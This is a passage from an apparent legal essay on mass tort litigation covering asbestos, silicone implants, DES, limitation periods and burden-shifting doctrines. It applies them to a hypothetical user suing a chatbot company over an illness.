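Even after *Borel*, asbestos claimants had to keep proving their cases. Judge Goldberg's 1981 opinion for the same court held that *Borel* had not established that all asbestos products were unreasonably dangerous. The law professor Francis McGovern, who helped judges manage asbestos litigation, thought this repetition was useful. In *Resolving Mature Mass Tort Litigation* (1989), he called a mass claim "mature" once the parties had exchanged all the important evidence, several juries had reached verdicts, and the claimants' case still looked strong.

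On McGovern's account, companies tend to win the early trials because they have better information and more experience. Borel's lawyer had lost a similar case for another Texas insulator in 1969. But each trial brings out documents and expert testimony that later claimants can reuse. Once a claimant wins, more lawyers take cases and more victims come forward, while appeal courts decide the new legal questions. Eventually both sides have seen enough verdicts to predict what a typical claim is worth and can settle the rest in bulk.

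Asbestos litigation broadly followed this path. The 1935 letter became evidence in later cases. By 2002, about 730,000 Americans had made claims. McGovern's account explains why the first people to sue over an injury often lose even when they are right. It also implies that sick people must wait while others test the claim, and many die first, as Borel did. American judges have nevertheless used McGovern's idea to slow cases down. In 1996 the court that had decided *Borel* refused to let millions of smokers pursue their nicotine addiction claims in one class action, partly because too few such claims had gone to trial.

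### Silicone implants

Compensation for silicone breast implants came before scientists had established whether the implants caused disease. In 1984 a jury in San Francisco awarded about $1.7 million to a woman who blamed her implants for an immune disorder, and in 1991 another jury awarded $7.3 million. Both juries saw internal documents suggesting that the manufacturer, Dow Corning, had tested its implants poorly and played down leaks. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration restricted silicone implants because manufacturers had not proved them safe, which many people took to mean that they were dangerous. Thousands of women sued. In 1994 manufacturers agreed to a settlement of about $4.25 billion, and more than 400,000 women registered for it. Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

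The first large studies appeared only as the companies were settling. In June 1994 researchers at the Mayo Clinic reported that 749 women with implants were no more likely to have connective tissue disease than 1,498 similar women without them. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, reviewed the research and found no convincing evidence that implants cause disease throughout the body. It did find that ruptures, hardened tissue and repeat operations were common.

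The physician Marcia Angell explained in *Science on Trial* (1996) how so many women could sincerely but mistakenly believe that their implants had made them ill. If 1 per cent of 100 million women have implants and 1 per cent have a connective tissue disease, about 10,000 will have both by chance. Dow Corning's internal documents were evidence that the company had been careless, but they had no bearing on whether implants can cause disease. Similarly, emails showing that an AI company ignored warnings about its chatbot could anger a jury without proving that chatbots cause psychosis.

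The women still had a case. Many had ruptures or needed further operations, and the settlement covered some of those injuries too. The manufacturers had sold implants for about 30 years without doing the research that would have answered the question, and the lawsuits helped prompt that research. Regulators have since linked textured implants to a rare lymphoma, which was not the disease the women sued over in the 1990s.

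### What a table of delays leaves out

The table gives approximate dates for nine injuries. DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to pregnant women, caused cancer in some of their daughters.

| Injury | First warning | Accepted science | First major court win | Statute or regulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental injury from fright | 1866 | 1980 (post-traumatic stress disorder) | 1884 (Ireland) | 1944 (New South Wales) |
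| Invasion of privacy | 1890 | Not applicable | 1905 (Georgia) | 1903 (New York) |
| Asbestos disease | 1898 | 1930 (asbestosis), 1964 (mesothelioma) | 1973 (US) | 1931 (UK) |
| Cancer from DES | 1938 (animals) | 1971 | 1980 (California) | 1986 (New York) |
| Cancer from US nuclear tests | 1953 | 1950s (radiation and leukaemia) | 1984, reversed 1987 | 1990 |
| Minamata disease | 1956 | 1959 | 1973 | 1969 |
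| Polio from oral vaccine | 1962 | 1964 | 1968 (US) | 1986 (US) |
| Sexual harassment | 1975 | Not applicable | 1977 (US) | 1991 (damages, US) |
| Systemic disease from silicone implants | 1982 | No link found (1999) | 1984 (US) | None |

Some of these dates are matters of judgement. For example, counting from Merewether and Price instead of Deane cuts the asbestos delay from 75 years to 43. Even so, the longest waits were for asbestos and DES, which caused physical injuries that took decades to appear. Courts accepted claims for invasion of privacy and sexual harassment sooner, although both needed a new legal category. The wait for vaccine-caused polio, which appears within weeks, was six years. Latency may therefore delay compensation more than legal novelty does, though nine cases are too few to establish this.

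The table also omits every injury that no court or legislature ever recognised. Nobody can list them all, and some probably never had a name. Including them would make the typical delay longer, since their victims are still waiting or died without compensation.

Most warnings that proved wrong are missing from the table too. Historians remember Deane because she was right about asbestos. In the European Environment Agency's second volume of *Late lessons* (2013), Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which other writers said regulators had acted on a false alarm. They judged only four to be real false alarms, including the American swine flu scare of 1976. Because they examined only alleged false alarms, their count cannot show how often early warnings in general are wrong. A judge or legislator who relied on the table alone would underestimate both how long victims wait and how often warnings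 are wrong.

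## When does the time to sue begin if no one could know of the injury?

Under the traditional rule in England and the United States, the limitation period began on the day of the injury or, for some toxic substances, on the day of the last exposure. A victim of a latent injury could therefore lose the right to sue before she could have known she was injured. England and most American states have since adopted some form of discovery rule, which starts the period when the victim knew, or should have known, of the injury and its cause. These jurisdictions differ on how much she must know for the period to start.

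### Claims that expired before anyone could make them

In *Cartledge v E. Jopling & Sons Ltd* (1963), seven steel dressers from Sunderland and the widows of two others sued an employer that had broken its duties under the Factories Act. They had a strong case but lost because they sued too late. They had six years to sue and began in 1956, but silica dust had started to scar the men's lungs before October 1950.

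Lord Reid called the rule "unreasonable and unjustifiable in principle" and said he would have rejected it if judges had been free to decide. But the Limitation Act 1939 postponed the start of the period only for fraud and mistake. He thought this implied that in every other case time ran whether or not anyone could discover the damage. Regular X-rays would not have helped the men, because the dust did substantial harm before it showed on any X-ray. By 1963 Parliament had cut the period for personal injury to three years, so the whole period might pass before even a closely monitored worker could sue. Lord Evershed added that the rule would push workers to have constant medical examinations and to sue prematurely.

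A committee under Mr Justice Edmund Davies was already studying the problem, and the Attorney-General declined to legislate until it reported, according to Hansard (1962), the official record of Parliament's debates. Parliament debated Antony Buck's Bill 15 weeks after the judgment (Hansard, 1963). It would have given a worker who learned the decisive facts too late 12 months from learning them to sue, if a judge gave permission. Another MP, Eric Fletcher, wanted simply to add undiscoverable claims to the exceptions for fraud and mistake. In reply, Buck gave the example of a pedestrian who bangs his head in a minor accident and develops epilepsy three years and a month later. Fletcher's clause would not have helped the pedestrian, because he knew at once that he could sue for a trivial sum.

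Buck's Bill became the Limitation Act 1963 that July. Lord Reid had asked for new legislation, but ten years later, in *Smith v Central Asbestos Co Ltd; Central Asbestos Co Ltd v Dodd*, he said the Act was arguably "the worst drafted Act on the statute book". Parliament replaced the scheme in 1975. English claimants now have three years to sue from the date they knew, or should have known, that they had a significant injury attributable to the defendant. Judges can also allow a later claim if they think it fair.

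### Breath by breath

The US Supreme Court had avoided the same result 14 years before *Cartledge*, in *Urie v. Thompson* (1949). Tom Urie had worked for about 30 years as a fireman on the steam locomotives of the Missouri Pacific Railroad. Locomotives dropped sand on the rails to give the wheels grip, and Urie said badly adjusted equipment had filled his cab with silica dust. In May 1940 he became too ill to work, and within weeks doctors diagnosed silicosis, a scarring of the lungs. He filed his claim on 25 November 1941 under a federal statute that gave railway workers three years to sue.

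The railroad argued that Urie had been breathing the dust since about 1910, must have contracted silicosis long before November 1938, and had therefore sued too late. Justice Rutledge replied that this would give Urie "only a delusive remedy", because it would treat him as having known his lungs were failing at a moment nobody could identify even in retrospect. Time limits normally run from when people have notice that someone has infringed their rights, and Rutledge did not think Congress had meant to punish "blameless ignorance". Urie's time to sue began when the accumulated effects of the dust became apparent.

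The court also considered treating each breath of dust as a separate wrong with its own three-year period. The theory has some logic, since every breath may have done a little harm, but it would have let Urie recover only for the dust he inhaled in his last 18 months at work. A man who had left the railroad, or moved to a job without dust, more than three years before his diagnosis would have received nothing. English asbestos workers faced a similar rule under the 1939 Act. According to *Smith v Central Asbestos Company Ltd*, men who had inhaled dust for more than ten years could have claimed only for the damage done in the last three, although most of it was done earlier.

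*Urie* interpreted a federal statute and did not bind state courts applying their own laws. New York continued to count from exposure until 1986.

### How much must the victim know?

Urie learned of his illness and its cause at about the same time. In *United States v. Kubrick* (1979), the Supreme Court had to decide what happens when the victim learns these things in stages. A government hospital treated Kubrick, a veteran, for an infected leg in April 1968 with the antibiotic neomycin. He soon began to lose his hearing, and in January 1969 a specialist told him that neomycin was quite possibly the cause. In June 1971 another doctor told him that the hospital should not have used it. Kubrick had two years to claim and sued after August 1972, so he was in time only if the period had begun in 1971.

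The court held, by six votes to three, that the time to sue had begun in January 1969, when Kubrick knew of his injury and its probable cause. Justice White accepted that a victim may be unable to discover a cause when the defendant controls the facts. But he wrote that once a victim knows who hurt him, he can ask other doctors and lawyers whether he has a case. Justice Stevens, dissenting, pointed out that Kubrick had made inquiries. The government had repeatedly denied any fault and had told him that a doctor blamed his deafness on his work as a machinist, though the doctor denied having said so.

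In California, when the time to sue begins depends on when the claimant suspected wrongdoing. Christine Jolly, the claimant in *Jolly v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1988), learned in 1972 that her mother had taken DES while pregnant with her. In 1978 surgeons removed her womb and part of her vagina because of cancer. By then she believed that the drug's manufacturers had wronged her, but she could not find out which company had made her mother's pills. Later that year a California appeal court held that women in her position had no claim. The state's supreme court overruled that decision in March 1980, and Jolly sued almost a year later.

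Jolly had only one year to sue, and the Supreme Court of California held unanimously that the year had begun no later than 1978. Under the federal rule in *Kubrick*, the time to sue begins once the victim knows of the injury and its cause. California also requires her to suspect wrongdoing, but she needs no evidence of it, and judges will assume that she knew whatever a reasonable search would have revealed. The court said that once Jolly suspected wrongdoing, she had to look for the facts herself, and it listed newspaper articles about DES that she could have found.

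Jolly had really been waiting for the law to change. The court said that a new precedent does not revive expired claims, because otherwise every change in the law would reopen decades of old disputes. It also thought the rule encouraged people to challenge bad precedents, as another DES victim, Judith Sindell, had done in 1976. The rule is especially hard on people with unrecognised injuries, who have to sue while courts are still refusing claims like theirs.

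New York's 1986 statute gives people three years to sue after discovering an injury caused by the latent effects of a "substance". In 1997, the state's highest court held that the three years start when the victim discovers the illness, even if its cause is still unknown. A victim who learns the cause within five years of discovering the illness may have one more year, but she must prove that science could not have identified the cause before her original time expired. Of these rules, this one comes closest to starting the clock only when a scientific link is published.

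Suppose Ruth stops using her companion chatbot in December 2025. A doctor diagnoses her with an illness in March 2027, and in June 2029 tells her that the chatbot probably caused it. In September 2030 she reads that the company ignored warnings, and for the first time suspects wrongdoing. In May 2034 researchers publish the first study showing that such chatbots can cause her illness. The table gives every rule a three-year period, so only the starting point differs.

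| What starts the period | Start | Last month to sue |
|---|---|---|
| Last use of the chatbot | December 2025 | December 2028 |
| Discovery of the illness | March 2027 | March 2030 |
| Knowledge of the illness and its cause (*Kubrick*) | June 2029 | June 2032 |
| Suspicion of wrongdoing (*Jolly*) | September 2030 | September 2033 |
| Published scientific link | May 2034 | May 2037 |

Under every rule except the last, Ruth would have to sue before the study appears. She would then struggle to prove general causation, and if she lost, she could not sue again once the study came out. New York's extra year would not help her, because the study appears seven years after her diagnosis, and a court might also refuse to treat conversations as a substance.

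Under *Jolly*, the time to sue could easily start earlier. Newspapers already report lawsuits over chatbots, so a California judge might decide that Ruth should have suspected wrongdoing as soon as her doctor named the cause, in June 2029.

### A deadline that ignores discovery

A statute of repose sets a final deadline for suing that runs from the defendant's act or sale, even if the victim could not have known of the injury. In *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), an electronics manufacturer had stored toxic solvents at its plant in Asheville, North Carolina, and sold the site in 1987 with a promise that it was environmentally sound. Local landowners said they learned in 2009 that chemicals had contaminated their well water. They sued in 2011, within the three years allowed by the state's discovery rule. But North Carolina also barred any claim brought more than ten years after the defendant's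 last act, so their claim had expired in 1997.

In 1986 a federal statute imposed a discovery rule on state pollution claims. Experts advising Congress had also recommended repealing statutes of repose, but the Supreme Court held by seven to two that Congress had overridden only limitation periods. Barclay (2015), in *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger*, explains that judges can suspend a limitation period for children and people without mental capacity, but a statute of repose allows no such exceptions. A teenager harmed by a chatbot could therefore lose part or all of a repose period before becoming an adult.

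Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, warned that the ruling encouraged polluters to hide a hazard until the cut-off had passed. Barclay finds this unpersuasive, because polluters cannot control when a disease appears and only five states had a statute of repose that might apply. But a company can hide its own evidence, as Chisso did with its cat experiment. Barclay also cites the law professor Richard Epstein, who thought deliberate concealment should revive a claim.

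In Ruth's case, a 10-year statute of repose running from December 2025 would end in December 2035 and cut 17 months off the latest deadline in the table. The EU's new product liability rules combine a limit of three years from discovery with a final cut-off at 10 years, or 25 for latent injuries.

### Reopening expired claims

Legislatures can let people sue after their time has expired by opening a limited period called a revival window. New York did this in 1986 for victims of DES, asbestos and three other named substances, giving them one year to bring claims that the old exposure rule had barred. A New York woman with Jolly's history could have sued during the window. The state's highest court upheld it in 1989.

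North Carolina exempted groundwater pollution from its statute of repose about three weeks after *Waldburger*. The change came too late for Marines and their families who had drunk contaminated water at Camp Lejeune, a military base in the state. A federal appeals court held that the amendment could not take away protection a defendant had already gained, and Barclay thought their claims probably could not succeed.

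Congress revived the Camp Lejeune claims in August 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Approves Historic Number of Settlements for Camp Lejeune Victims*, the law covers people exposed to the water between 1953 and 1987 whose illness was at least "as likely as not" due to it. They had two years to claim, and Roll Call's *Victims of Camp Lejeune's tainted water inch closer to amends* (2026) reports more than 400,000 claims. The U.S. government's *Notice of CLJA Settlement Status Pursuant to Court Order* (2026) counts 3,733 lawsuits by 13 April, about two dozen of them then heading for trial. Because the defendant was the federal government, Congress was giving up the government's own defence, which a company would have fought harder to keep.

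### The case for time limits

Defendants have good reasons to want time limits. The Edmund Davies committee, as Hansard records, wanted to protect them from old claims after records had disappeared and witnesses had forgotten. It also thought that people should eventually be able to treat an incident as closed. Companies also argue that insurers cannot price claims that arrive so long after the policy is sold. An insurer that covered an asbestos manufacturer in 1950 had to set its premium 14 years before Selikoff published his results. If insurers cannot estimate future claims, they may charge far more or refuse cover, and a business may have no insurance when the claims arrive.

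Lost evidence often hurts the claimant more, because she has to prove her case. Jolly could not identify a manufacturer partly because her mother's doctor had died and the pharmacist could not remember the brand. Lost evidence also hurts a defendant when the employees who could have explained its precautions have died. But Lord Reid pointed out that the law already exposes defendants to old claims whenever the damage happens late. In a 1959 case, seven years passed between the careless act and the injury. He saw little practical difference between damage that occurs late and damage that nobody can discover until late.

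Buck told the Commons that insurers broadly accepted his Bill, as did employers and trade unions, although it gave victims only 12 months to sue. Barring a claim also leaves the loss with a sick person, who is even less able than a company to insure against a disease nobody has identified. Finality is a better argument for a time limit than insurance, but it supports a long cut-off more than a short one. Even a 25-year cut-off would exclude many people with mesothelioma.

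### No diagnosis, no logs, no model

The court could use the date of Urie's diagnosis. Someone whose condition has no name may have only a series of bad months, and the defendant can argue that the time to sue began with the earliest. CMS's *Industrial disease claims* describes a carpenter whose doctors diagnosed asbestosis in 2017. The defendant argued that he had known of his condition much earlier, partly because he had allegedly told a former employer in 2004 that he had trouble breathing. The judge warned against giving such remarks too much weight, but Jolly lost largely because she admitted under questioning that in 1978 she had felt wronged. A chatbot user might leave thousands of dated remarks like the carpenter's. If Ruth had typed in 2025 that the app was making her ill, the company could quote her message to show that her time to sue had already begun.

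A new diagnosis would probably help Ruth more than a new legal category. If doctors identify a disorder in 2032 and tell her she has it, she has learned a fact about herself, and discovery rules protect people who could not have known such facts, though a New York judge might still say her symptoms were enough to start the clock. If a court instead decides in 2032 that grief over a withdrawn chatbot counts as damage, only the law has changed, and under *Jolly* her claim would stay expired unless a legislature opened a revival window.

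A discovery rule extends the deadline but does not preserve evidence. Ruth could learn in 2029 that the chatbot had made her ill but have no record of what it wrote because the chat logs had been deleted. The company could hardly complain about lost evidence if it had deleted the logs itself, although data protection law discourages firms from keeping personal messages indefinitely. Judges may postpone the deadline if a defendant deliberately concealed the facts, but routine deletion after 30 days would be harder to call concealment.

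The defendant's last act is hard to date when the company keeps replacing the model. CTS sold its site once, in 1987, but a chatbot company may change its product every few weeks under the same name. If a judge counts from the day the company withdrew the model Ruth used, a statute of repose could expire while the service is still running. If the judge treats every update as a new act, the period might never expire. The company might also argue that each model, or even each conversation, caused a separate injury with its own deadline. Rutledge rejected that reasoning about the railroad's dust, but all of Urie's dust came from one employer. If three developers had supplied Ruth's models in turn, the first could argue that its part in her illness ended years before she sued.

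## Who must prove the cause when the evidence is missing?

If Ruth sues in time but the chat logs are gone, or the app never recorded which developer's model answered her, she would normally lose. Judges have sometimes found this unfair, usually when the defendant had plainly been careless and only proof that this caused the injury was missing. Some have let the claimant rely on an inference. Others have used burden-shifting, which requires the defendant to disprove what the claimant would normally have to prove. In a few cases, judges have accepted proof that the defendant merely increased the risk.

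### The unconscious patient

In 1939 Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed in a Californian hospital and woke with a sharp pain near his right shoulder. The muscles wasted, and he could no longer lift his arm. The last thing he remembered before the operation was the anaesthetist laying him back against two hard objects. He sued the surgeon, the anaesthetist, the hospital's owner, the doctor who had diagnosed him and the nurses. They replied that he could not say which of them had hurt him, or with what, and the trial judge dismissed his case.

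The Supreme Court of California revived Ybarra's claim in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". The doctrine allows a court to infer negligence from an accident if three conditions hold: such accidents do not ordinarily happen without negligence, something under the defendant's exclusive control caused this one, and the claimant did not contribute to it. Ybarra met the first condition because an appendix operation should not injure a healthy shoulder, and the third because he was asleep. He could not meet the second because no single defendant had controlled everything that touched him. Chief Justice Gibson relaxed that condition because the doctrine is meant for cases in which the defendants have access to the evidence and the victim does not. Everyone who had control of the patient or the equipment therefore had "the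 burden of initial explanation".

This is a small departure from the normal rule in theory, since a defendant only has to give an explanation that answers the inference, but it was harsher in practice. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1949), every defendant except the hospital's owner testified at the second trial that they saw nothing that could have caused the injury. The judge still found against all of them, and the appeal court upheld the judgment, even though some of the defendants had probably done nothing to Ybarra's shoulder.

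### The two hunters

Charles Summers went quail hunting with two other men in November 1945. A bird flew up between them, and both of his companions fired shotguns in his direction from 75 yards away. One pellet hit his eye and another his lip. The eye injury accounted for most of the damages, and the pellet that caused it could have come from only one gun. The chance that either man had fired it was 50 per cent, and Summers had to prove that the chance was greater than that for the man he held responsible.

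In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California held that, because both hunters had been negligent towards Summers, each had "to absolve himself if he can". This meant proving that the pellet was not his, not merely offering an explanation. Neither could, so the court held them jointly and severally liable, which means that a claimant can recover the whole loss from any one defendant. Otherwise both hunters would have escaped liability, although one of them had certainly shot Summers.

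The court added that defendants are usually in a better position to know who caused an injury, though this was hardly true of two hunters who fired at about the same moment. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California acknowledged this and held that the burden of proof can shift even if the defendants know no more than the victim. But the rule requires every possible wrongdoer to be in court. Both hunters were, so the one who caused the injury was certain to be among those held liable. About 200 companies had made the drug DES, and only five were involved in Judith Sindell's appeal, so quite possibly none of the five had made the pills her mother took. The court therefore declined to apply the hunters' rule unchanged and divided liability by market share instead.

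### Increasing the risk

British judges went further in *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1973). Mr McGhee developed dermatitis from brick dust while working in a kiln. Nobody was at fault for the dust in the kiln, but his employer was negligent in not providing showers, which meant he cycled home each day still caked in dust and sweat. The medical experts agreed that washing would have reduced his risk, but could not say by how much or whether it would have prevented the dermatitis. The House of Lords held the employer liable anyway. In the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Lord Phillips explained that most of the judges in *McGhee* had treated adding to the risk of dermatitis as equivalent to helping to cause it.

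In 1988 the House of Lords refused to do the same for Martin Wilsher, a premature baby who had gone blind. Hospital staff had negligently given him too much oxygen, but his blindness had four other possible causes, none of which involved fault. Nothing showed that the oxygen had harmed him, whereas brick dust was the only possible cause of McGhee's dermatitis.

Mesothelioma cases tested the distinction. Thomas Fox spent up to two years in the 1950s insulating pipes, covered in asbestos dust from head to foot. He then worked for decades in the Liverpool docks, where he handled sacks of asbestos for employers his widow could not identify. Doctors could not say whether one fibre, a few or many had started the cancer, so nobody could say whose asbestos had caused it. The Court of Appeal rejected his widow's claim and two others like it, refusing to start "distorting the law to accommodate the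 exigencies of a very hard case", as quoted in CMS's *House of Lords asbestos judgment marks significant development*.

In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), the House of Lords allowed all three claims. A worker with mesothelioma could now sue any employer that had negligently exposed him to asbestos and so materially increased his risk. An employer could no longer avoid liability by arguing that another firm's asbestos might have caused the disease. It had to show that it had taken proper care, or that its asbestos was too little or came too late to matter. Lord Bingham limited the exception to cases in which the limits of science prevented proof and the court could rule out every cause except asbestos at work.

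Four years later, in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords reconsidered how much each employer should pay. Mr Barker had breathed asbestos while working for two negligent companies, one of which had since become insolvent, and again as a self-employed plasterer, when he took too little care for his own safety. The court held that his widow could still use the exception, but decided by four to one that each employer was liable only for its own share of the damages, in proportion to the risk it had created. Lawyers call this several liability.

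This could leave a family with very little. Mr Patterson, whose case the judges heard with Barker's, had worked for four negligent employers. Two of them, which accounted for 83 per cent of the time he was exposed to asbestos, were insolvent, as were their insurers. If the court divided the risk by time, his family would recover only 17 per cent of the damages. Within three months of the judgment, Parliament passed the Compensation Act 2006, which restored joint and several liability only for mesothelioma. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), a man with lung cancer had worked for six negligent employers, and the Court of Appeal upheld an award that made each pay in proportion to the risk it had added.

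Enid Costello's case shows how far *Fairchild* and the Act together can extend liability. She worked at a factory in Cheshire from 1966 to 1984, mostly away from the dusty factory floor, and died of mesothelioma at 74. Everyone breathes some asbestos in ordinary air. The trial judge estimated that the factory had raised her risk from 24 in a million to just over 28, an increase of 18 per cent, and dismissed the claim because the air was the more likely cause. The UK Supreme Court held the company liable for the whole loss. On the judge's figures, there was only about a 15 per cent chance that she would have avoided the disease without the factory's asbestos. Lord Phillips called the consequences of the Act for such employers "draconian" but said that Parliament had willed them.

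### A vaccine without a proven link

All these courts knew that the dust, the pellets or the asbestos could cause the injury. French judges have had to decide cases in which it was unclear whether a product could cause the injury at all. A man known in court as Mr W had three injections of a hepatitis B vaccine between December 1998 and July 1999. He developed symptoms in August 1999, and doctors diagnosed multiple sclerosis the following year. He and his family sued the manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, in 2006. They relied on the timing of his symptoms and on the fact that neither he nor his family had a history of the disease. French law allows judges to infer a cause from such evidence if it is "serious, specific and consistent". A court in Nanterre found for the family, but an appeal court in Paris eventually rejected the claim because there was no scientific consensus that the vaccine could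 cause the disease.

France's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether such inferences were compatible with the 1985 product liability directive, which requires the victim to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The Court held that they were in *N. W contre Sanofi Pasteur MSD SNC* (2017), reasoning that if judges insisted on medical proof when research had neither confirmed nor ruled out a link, nobody could hold the producer liable. This approach departs least from the normal rule in form, because the victim keeps the burden of proof. The producer need only offer evidence that makes another explanation at least as plausible, because the victim loses if the judge remains undecided. But the approach may go furthest in substance, since a judge can find that a product caused one person's disease before scientists have shown that it causes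 the disease in anyone.

The court also set limits, according to its press release, *Where there is a lack of scientific consensus* (2017). Before finding a producer liable, judges must consider its evidence and conclude that a defect in the product is the most plausible explanation for the harm. Neither legislatures nor courts may decide in advance that certain facts, such as a short interval between injection and illness, automatically prove the link. The EU's new product liability rules create presumptions by statute, but these are rebuttable, meaning the court takes a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it.

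Smillie, Eccleston-Turner and Cooper (2017), in *C-621/15*, accuse the court of distorting the science. They argue that the phrase "neither confirms nor rules out" suggests the research was evenly balanced, when the great majority of studies had found no valid link. The evidence before the Paris court supports their criticism. Between 92 and 95 per cent of people with multiple sclerosis have no family history of it, so Mr W's lack of one is almost no evidence of what caused his illness. The disease also probably begins months or years before the first symptoms, so his may have started before his first injection. Reports of other cases are weak evidence too, because many people will fall ill by coincidence after a mass vaccination campaign, as Marcia Angell showed for breast implants. The EU court had decided only what a judge may consider, and in October 2017 the French court upheld the rejection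 of the family's claim.

### Is this liability without causation?

If nobody can know which hunter fired the pellet, whoever has to prove it will lose. Critics object that giving defendants a burden they cannot meet amounts to liability without causation. The judges in *Fairchild* largely conceded this. Lord Bingham accepted that an employer might have to pay for harm it had not caused, and Lord Rodger called the result "rough justice".

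But the normal rule has the same flaw. Of the defendants who lose because they are 60 per cent likely to have caused an injury, four in ten did not cause it. A better test is whether defendants pay, over many cases, for about as much harm as they cause. Splitting the damages between two careless hunters meets this test. If one hunter in each of 100 such pairs shot someone, the 200 hunters would together pay for exactly 100 injuries, all caused by careless hunters. Holding employers liable under *Fairchild* also meets the test if negligent employers were the only source of asbestos and all of them can still pay. When some are insolvent, the others have to pay their share.

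Mrs Costello's employer fails the test. Among 100 workers with her exposure and her disease, about 15 would not have become ill without the factory's asbestos, but the company would have to compensate all 100. Nobody else would owe them compensation, because the main alternative cause was ordinary air. Under the normal rule the company would have compensated none of them, which is also wrong. Paying each worker 15 per cent of their damages, as *Barker* would have required, comes closest to the harm done. Lord Phillips doubted that such figures were reliable enough to decide causation, since doses of asbestos from different sources may combine to cause the cancer. If they do, the factory may have contributed to more than 15 of the cases.

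In *Barker*, Lord Hoffmann treated the risk of cancer as the damage, so that an employer paid only for what it had certainly caused. Lady Hale agreed with splitting the damages among employers but thought that the workers were suing over the cancer itself. Healthy workers who had breathed asbestos also faced the risk, but Lord Hoffmann did not suggest that they could sue. A year later, he and his colleagues rejected the claims of men with pleural plaques, who had also pointed to their risk of future disease.

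Lord Bingham's argument from incentives is more convincing. Without the exception, an employer could expose its workers to asbestos and never pay damages for mesothelioma, if it hired only people other firms had already exposed. Lord Phillips imagined four negligent employers, each responsible for a quarter of a worker's exposure. Under the normal rule all four would escape liability, although together they had certainly killed him. These arguments justify moving the burden of proof when every likely cause was somebody's negligence. They are much weaker when the main alternative is bad luck, as it was for the premature baby.

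### When the developer holds the logs

*Ybarra* is the closest precedent for an injury involving an opaque AI model. The developer has the logs, the test results and the record of which version was running, just as only the hospital's staff could know what had happened during the operation. The objection about impossible burdens is also weaker here, because a company with complete logs can show that its model did not write a particular message. If the company has deleted its logs, it is at least partly responsible for the missing evidence. In Sindell's case, by contrast, the California court did not blame the makers of DES for the missing evidence, which it attributed mainly to the passage of time.

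The analogy works well for some accidents. Suppose software controlling a hospital drug pump gives a sleeping patient ten times the prescribed dose. That should not happen if everyone takes care, the patient did nothing to cause it, and only the hospital and its suppliers can find out whether the model, the pump or the settings were at fault.

Ruth's breakdown is different because people can have breakdowns when nobody has been negligent, and because she was awake and wrote half of the conversation. The logs would record what the chatbot told her, and the test results might show what the company knew, but neither would show whether she would have become ill anyway. The developer may also be unable to explain why the model produced a given reply, whereas an anaesthetist can usually say what he did. A court could reasonably require a company to show how it had tested and monitored its chatbot,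 but requiring it to explain the model's internal workings might impose a burden that no developer could meet.

The table applies each rule to Ruth's claim.

| Rule | What Ruth must prove | How a company can escape | Who bears the remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ybarra* | Such injuries do not normally happen without negligence, and the companies controlled what caused hers | By explaining what happened and showing that it took care | Any company that cannot explain |
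| *Summers* | Every company was negligent towards her, one of them injured her, and all are in court | By proving that its model was not responsible | The companies, each for the whole loss |
| *Fairchild* and *Barker* | Science cannot identify the source, and each company negligently added to the same kind of risk | By showing that it took care or added almost nothing | Each company for its share, Ruth for the rest |
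| *W v Sanofi Pasteur* | A defect in the chatbot is the most plausible explanation | By making another explanation as plausible | Ruth |

The hunters' rule might help Ruth if three developers supplied models to the app and nobody recorded whose model gave the harmful advice, but only if all three had been negligent, as both hunters were. If two of them had built and tested their models carefully, she could not make them prove that their models didn't give the advice merely because the third developer had been careless. She might do better to sue the company that ran the app, which chose the models and failed to keep a record.

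*Fairchild* would probably not help Ruth, because Lord Bingham's exception was for gaps in scientific knowledge, not missing records such as a log. The exception might help someone who had used several chatbots that all encouraged the same delusion, if researchers had shown that such encouragement can cause psychosis. Lord Hoffmann required the competing causes to work in the same way, and refused to extend the exception to a lung cancer that either asbestos or smoking might have caused. Ruth's lost job and her depression at twenty would be competing causes of a different kind, like the smoking.

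Her medical history would also weaken a claim like Mr W's. A user with no such history who became psychotic within weeks of downloading a chatbot would have a stronger case, especially if many others had reported the same thing. But suppose ten million people start using a chatbot, and one person in 1,000 develops psychosis each year. About 800 of the users will become psychotic in their first month even if the chatbot is harmless. A judge who saw only those 800 reports could easily conclude that the chatbot was the most plausible explanation.

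## Who pays when the victim cannot tell which company caused the injury?

A claimant may be able to prove that a product made her ill without knowing which company manufactured it. Thousands of American women were in this position in the 1970s because their mothers had taken the drug DES. Some courts responded with market-share liability, which divides the loss among the product's makers in proportion to their sales.

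### One formula, hundreds of makers

British researchers first made DES in the late 1930s and never patented it. In 1947 the US Food and Drug Administration began approving it for preventing miscarriages, and in the early 1950s the agency stopped requiring new makers to apply for approval. Between 200 and 300 companies eventually sold the drug, all using the same formula, and by one estimate between 1.5 and 3 million pregnant women took it. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it, and the agency told companies to stop promoting it for use in pregnancy.

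Therese Collins was born in Milwaukee in 1958. When she was 17, surgeons removed her uterus, part of her vagina and several lymph nodes because of cancer, and her bladder stopped working. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *Collins v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1984), her mother remembered a little white pill, smaller than an aspirin, but not where she had bought it. The drug companies' evidence showed that at least 120 of them were selling pills of the same strength at the time. Pharmacists often filled prescriptions with whatever they had in stock, even if the doctor had specified a brand, and the companies had lost or never kept many of their records.

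### The theories that failed

Judith Sindell had had a malignant bladder tumour surgically removed and needed regular examinations in case she developed another cancer. She sued 11 companies, but the trial judge dismissed her case because she could not say which of them had made the DES pills her mother took. Most earlier DES claimants had lost for the same reason. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered three existing theories that might have helped her. It refused to apply the first, the two hunters' rule, without changes.

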